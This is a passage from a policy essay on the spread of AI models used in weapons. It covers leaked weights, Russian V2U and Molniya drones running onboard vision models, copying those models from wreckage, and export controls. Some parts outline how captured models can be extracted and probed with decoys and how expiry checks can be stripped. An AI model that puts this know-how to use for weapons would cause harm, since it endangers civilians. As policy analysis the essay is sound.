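If nobody can get a leaked model back, the remaining option is to protect its targets so that it is less useful. Governments considered the same approach for missiles. After the 2002 attack on an Israeli airliner in Kenya, the US Department of Homeland Security began a two-year programme to adapt military anti-missile equipment for airliners. RAND estimated in 2005 that equipping 6,800 American airliners would cost about $11 billion, or $1.6 million per aircraft. Airlines never widely adopted the equipment. Schroeder considered the benefits of these programmes less certain than those of securing and destroying missiles.

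Software defences are much cheaper to distribute. Every airliner needs its own equipment, but a company that fixes a flaw in its software can send the fix to every customer for almost nothing. Free copying makes a leaked model impossible to recover, but it also helps people defend against that model.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, built a general argument on this in 2025. A new ability first appears in a few expensive models, then becomes cheap enough for almost anyone over the following months or years. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to prepare. On this view, stopping the spread permanently is unrealistic and would require intrusive control over computers and the people who use them. Security for weights, export controls and takedowns are useful only for the time they gain.

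The buffer may be too short. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which leaves little time to find flaws, write repairs and get people to install them. Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8 per cent were still open after a year. So a buffer of several months would probably be enough for most organisations once a repair existed, but the slowest would still be exposed. A repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

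Advocates of open models object that if only a few companies have the strongest models during the buffer, only the defenders those companies choose can use them. A small firm that writes software for water utilities may be left out, and may learn about flaws in its software at the same time as attackers. Restricted releases such as Anthropic's Mythos programme reduce this problem only for the organisations given access.

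Another objection is that non-proliferation has sometimes done more than buy time. More than 80 years after the first nuclear test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has built a reliable defence against a large attack. If Toner's argument had guided nuclear policy, governments might have given up on control too early. But nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce, hard to make and measurable by inspectors. Running a leaked model takes only computers, so the nuclear record is weak evidence that anyone could contain one for decades. It better supports the case for strict security before a leak.

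The buffer argument is weakest in biology, where defences arrive slowly, but some preparation is possible. Many companies that make DNA to order already check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. These checks protect people whichever AI model the customer has used, but in most countries they are voluntary, so a customer refused by one company can try another.

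## Weapons that carry AI models

Some weapons now carry trained AI models. Russia and Ukraine use drones with a small onboard computer and a model that lets the drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. Officials can license, count and trace the drone like any other weapon, but whoever picks up the wreckage may be able to copy the model. Governments can recover missiles through buybacks, but a buyback would not remove copies of a model.

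### What the weapon contains

The V2U is a Russian drone that explodes on its target. Ukrainian military intelligence described captured examples in June 2025, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) summarises the findings. The drone has a Chinese electric motor and a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Its computer is a Jetson Orin, a small module that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars, mainly to builders of robots and camera systems.

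The computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a model that finds and labels objects in pictures, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The company Ultralytics published YOLOv5 with its weights in 2020, and anyone can train it further on labelled images of whatever they want it to find.

The V2U also carries a 128-gigabyte drive. Ukrainian intelligence thinks the drive holds pictures of the terrain, which the software compares with the camera's view to navigate without satellites. Early V2Us had a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that let a pilot take over.

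| Part | How well existing arms controls cover it |
|---|---|
| **Airframe and warhead** | Well. Governments license them, and makers can number them |
| **Computer** | Poorly. It is a civilian product with many resellers |
| **Model** | Partly. A model built for a listed weapon needs a licence, but the published model it started from does not |
| **Target and terrain data** | Partly. Rules on military technical data cover some of it, but not ordinary photographs |
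| **Software updates** | Well on paper, but officials can rarely see them |

Suppose a country imports 50 drones whose software recognises only tanks. If the maker later sends a version that recognises people, it is probably exporting controlled software and needs a licence, but the file travels over the internet and does not pass through customs. If the importer's own engineers write the new version, no export takes place. In both cases, an inspector who counts the drones at the depot and checks their serial numbers would not detect the change.

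In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that training data is a bigger gap in export rules. The rules already cover much of the hardware and software in AI systems, they argue, but a military model is set apart by the data it learned from. They suggest restricting data that supports intelligence, surveillance and target-finding. They also note that rules based on training computation miss small models built for one military task. Their proposal could catch a private collection of labelled infrared images of tanks, but it would do less about photographs that anyone can collect, or about an army that gathers its own data. CSIS reports that the maker of Russia's Lancet drone seems to have retrained its software on larger and better data sets during the war.

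The model has to be on board the weapon because an enemy can jam the connection to a distant server. Hosted access gives AI developers their best control over customers, but a hosted model cannot guide a drone whose connection is jammed.

### What investigators found in the wreckage

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. Ukrainian officials say its operators aimed it at the station and its software then chose the final target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the tanks (The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026)).

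The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its evidence. Other Molniyas that came down in the city had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that attacked on 6 July sent no radio signals. The wrecks contained Jetson Orin modules, which Nvidia identified from photographs. Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted, so their experts could view the stored terrain images and read code listing the kinds of target the software was meant to attack.

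This evidence comes from one side in a war, and the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas are the strongest sign of autonomy, since a pilot cannot steer a drone without some kind of link. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) adds that finding a computer in a wreck proves only that it was on board. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced a Jetson Orin in Russia's new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, but said only that the part might indicate the use of AI.

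Simpler machine vision is much more common. An operator picks the target, and the software holds the drone on course for the last stretch of the flight. Ukrainian troops recovered an early example in the Kherson region after jamming brought it down. Its computer was an Orange Pi 5, a hobbyist board that costs 120 to 150 dollars (Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*).

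The parts mostly reached Russia through ordinary trade. CSIS examined 705 AI-related components that Ukraine had recovered from Russian drones and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. The Jetson in the cruise missile dates from March 2025, three years after Western governments restricted such sales to Russia. Nvidia says that it does not sell the modules there and cannot track each one through its resellers. According to customs data cited by Jackson, Hong Kong senders shipped about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods to Russia in the last five months of 2023, although that figure covers all Nvidia products.

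Nobody has said publicly that the Ukrainian experts copied the trained model out of a Molniya. They probably could have, because if outsiders can read a computer's code and images, the model's weights are unlikely to be protected. Investigators evidently got into the V2U's files too, since CSIS cites an analysis of its recovered software that pointed to new versions in development, including one for carrying supplies. Similarly detailed public examinations from the Middle East are hard to find.

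### From one wreck to many copies

Copying a captured aircraft used to take years. Iran had the American RQ-170 by December 2011 but did not unveil its own version until May 2014. Making copies also required engines, bodies and a factory.

Copying a model takes much less. The version of YOLOv5 called "small" has 7.2 million parameters:

7.2 million × 2 bytes ≈ 14 megabytes

That is about 100,000 times smaller than the Kimi K3 download. It would transfer in under 12 seconds at 10 megabits per second, a limit that could delay the theft of a large model for weeks. Nobody has published which version the V2U uses, but the largest standard versions are only about 12 times bigger. Someone who recovers one working model and wants 1,000 armed drones can copy the model at no cost, but still has to find 1,000 airframes, warheads and computers.

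The value of a captured model depends on what it was trained to do. Ukraine has little use for a Russian model trained to find Ukrainian vehicles, because Ukraine needs to find Russian ones. The model would be more useful to a third party fighting an army with equipment similar to Ukraine's. The Lancet's software seems to recognise many Western vehicles, so a militia facing a Western-equipped army could use it unchanged.

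The captor can also use the model against its owner. With a copy on a laptop, Ukrainian engineers could test thousands of paint schemes, nets and decoys to find which ones the model misses. Russia would then have to retrain it. An enemy who captures an ordinary shell learns much less about how to avoid the next one.

### Protecting the model after a loss

The crudest protection, and one already in use, is to blow the drone up. The Orange Pi drone had a charge that should have destroyed it when it fell, but its operator had forgotten to arm the fuse. Some of the Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia also failed to explode and stayed largely intact. With so many launches, a small failure rate is enough. CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025:

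2,200 launches × 1 per cent failures = 22 intact drones in a month

The 1 per cent is only an assumption, but an enemy needs just one.

Ukraine has reportedly put malicious software on drones to sabotage their reuse after capture. Euromaidan Press, citing *Forbes*, describes software that burns out the USB port, blocks reprogramming or reveals the position of whoever flies the drone next. The evidence is a video on social media, so it is unclear how many drones have this software. The software would hinder a soldier who wants to reuse the drone, but a laboratory can remove the memory chip and read it directly.

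Nvidia's software for the Jetson Orin supports encrypted storage, so the Molniya's builders apparently chose not to use it or did not bother. Encryption would be harder to do well on a drone than in a data centre, because a drone that flies without a radio link cannot fetch a key from its owner and has to carry one. A soldier could load the key into temporary memory just before launch, so that it disappears when the power fails. This would protect most wrecks, but not a drone that lands with its battery still working. No published examination of a Russian drone has described such a system.

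Weapons usually carry small models because their small onboard computers cannot run large ones. If a model recognises only propane tanks, someone who captures the weapon and copies the model gains little beyond that ability. Small models are also cheap to make, so keeping one secret mainly protects the labelled data and the months of testing behind it.

Another proposal is target data that expires. American military GPS receivers work roughly this way. They need secret keys that the armed forces replace regularly, so a captured receiver eventually loses the encrypted signal. This works because the signal comes from outside the receiver, but a drone that finds its target with its own camera needs no outside signal. Its software would have to enforce the expiry date, and an engineer who can read the software can remove the check.

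Some data goes out of date without any such rule. The terrain images in a captured drone cover only the area where its owner meant to fly it, and the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that drone models need further training for new or complex surroundings. A captor with satellite pictures and engineers can overcome both problems, but a militia that lacks them might not be able to.

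### Civilian drones that become weapons

Many AI-equipped weapons were never exported as weapons. A small racing-style drone can serve as a bomber, a scout or a flying bomb, depending on what its owner attaches to it, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukrainian companies also develop stand-alone guidance software that works on many types of drone.

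The hardware has become very small. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile uses a unit weighing about 20 kilograms, with a 1980s-era Intel processor, to compare camera images with stored pictures of the ground. The "Susanin" module in newer Russian drones does a similar job on a board the size of a credit card, and engineers can move it from one type of drone to another (AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons).

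Civilian engineers and volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages from foam, plywood and commercial electronics, for about 300 dollars each. The Russian state paid for mass production after the design had proved effective. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version now has basic machine vision.

Most export controls cover little of what goes into these weapons. The Wassenaar lists of dual-use goods cover drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for an hour or more, and some that can fly for half an hour in strong wind, but many small drones fall below those limits. In September 2023 China, which makes most of the world's civilian drones, began licensing exports of some longer-range models and parts and banned the export of any civilian drone for military purposes. An exporter can still sell to a trader who claims a civilian use, such as wedding photography. The published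 AI model does not need to be diverted, because Ultralytics offers YOLOv5 to everyone under an open-source licence that does not exclude armies. Joseph Redmon, who created the original YOLO models, stopped working on computer vision in 2020 because of its military uses and effects on privacy, but other people continued to develop the models.

Of the parts in these weapons, the computer is the one whose supplier objects. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor that broke American export controls (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). Data-centre AI chips need licences for many destinations, but hardware that runs models locally does not (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*). Stricter licensing would burden schools and robot makers, and might not hurt Russia much. If Russian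 buyers paid the same 72 per cent premium that economists found for other controlled goods, a 300-dollar module would cost them 516 dollars. An army will pay that for a weapon that jamming cannot stop, and it can also use alternatives to the Jetson, such as the Orange Pi.

Explosives are harder to replace than the electronics, so a government that wants to stop conversions inside its territory will probably get more from guarding detonators, grenades and shells than from trying to control a 14-megabyte file.

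### Armed groups

Armed groups have used converted drones for about a decade, mostly with a person at the controls. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it after shooting it down. In January 2018 Russia said that 13 home-made drones had attacked its bases in Syria. The drones followed satellite coordinates, so they could hit a parked aircraft but not a moving lorry.

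The case most often cited as the first autonomous attack involved forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government. UN investigators reported in 2021 that these forces had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which had reached the country in breach of an arms embargo. The investigators said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not say that anyone had died in such an attack. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone cannot attack unless an operator tells it to.

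Armed groups have good reason to want machine vision, because training pilots takes time and practice drones, and these groups are often short of both. The Ukrainian commander who examined the Orange Pi drone said it makes a beginner about as good as an experienced pilot, because the pilot only has to bring the drone near the target and lock on. The Molniya's origins suggest that a few capable engineers could build a basic version.

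Making such a weapon reliable is harder. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 V2U drones a day in May 2025, partly to train the software, and no militia could match that. Even so, seven V2Us apparently abandoned their planned route that month and attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market in the Kharkiv region. Poor target recognition might deter an army that worries about hitting civilians, but it would not deter a group that wants to hit them.

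### General models on classified networks

Armed forces also use general models, the kind behind chatbots, for office work, intelligence analysis and planning. These can run in a data centre, so the supplier may be able to keep some control over them, and how much depends on who operates the computers.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the American military's classified networks. It said the models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, where someone could use them for autonomous weapons. OpenAI would operate the safeguards, and its staff with security clearances would stay involved. On these terms the company can still update or withdraw a model. But the contract also allowed all lawful uses, and outsiders cannot check what happens on a classified network.

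Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department that month showed suppliers that they can lose a customer by insisting on conditions of use. Anthropic's Claude models had reached classified networks through Amazon and the data company Palantir. The department wanted permission for every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. An arms exporter might lose a customer in the same way if it insisted on inspecting an ally's depots.

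A supplier has much less control over a model that the customer runs on its own isolated machines, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI's o3, and no control over a model whose weights have been published. CSIS reports that Russia builds government and military applications on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek instead of training large models from scratch.

Khlaaf and colleagues worry about diversion in the other direction. Commercial models learn from large amounts of personal information, which an adversary could extract and use to find people. They therefore suggest keeping military systems separate from commercial models and training commercial models without personal data. Separation would deny armies access to the best models, and removing personal data would be very expensive because companies train on text from much of the internet.

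### Export rules and the treaty talks

No treaty deals specifically with the export of autonomous weapons, so exporters have to apply general rules, such as the Arms Trade Treaty's test of whether the buyer is likely to commit serious violations. The United States puts sales of autonomous weapons through much the same approval process as other sensitive arms. SIPRI contrasts this with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where existing agreements give officials clear grounds for refusing a licence. States have not agreed which uses of AI in conventional weapons are dangerous enough to justify refusal.

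In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, endorsed 11 principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or buy a new weapon should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists will acquire it. This principle covers most of the problems of a captured drone, but it is not binding and does not specify any measures.

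In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against. The convention's members decide by consensus, so Russia can block a binding agreement there. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty without Russia, as other states did for landmines, but it would not bind Russia, whose drones attacked Zaporizhzhia.

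Like-minded exporters could adopt SIPRI's idea of making fully autonomous weapons a trigger for export controls now, without Russia's consent. Officials would then have to decide which weapons it covers, and the answer can change quickly, as the V2U drone shows. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had a modem through which a pilot could steer, but by October and November the modem was gone. An exporter that had approved the first version as a piloted drone would have had to notice that the modem, a part worth a few dollars, was missing.
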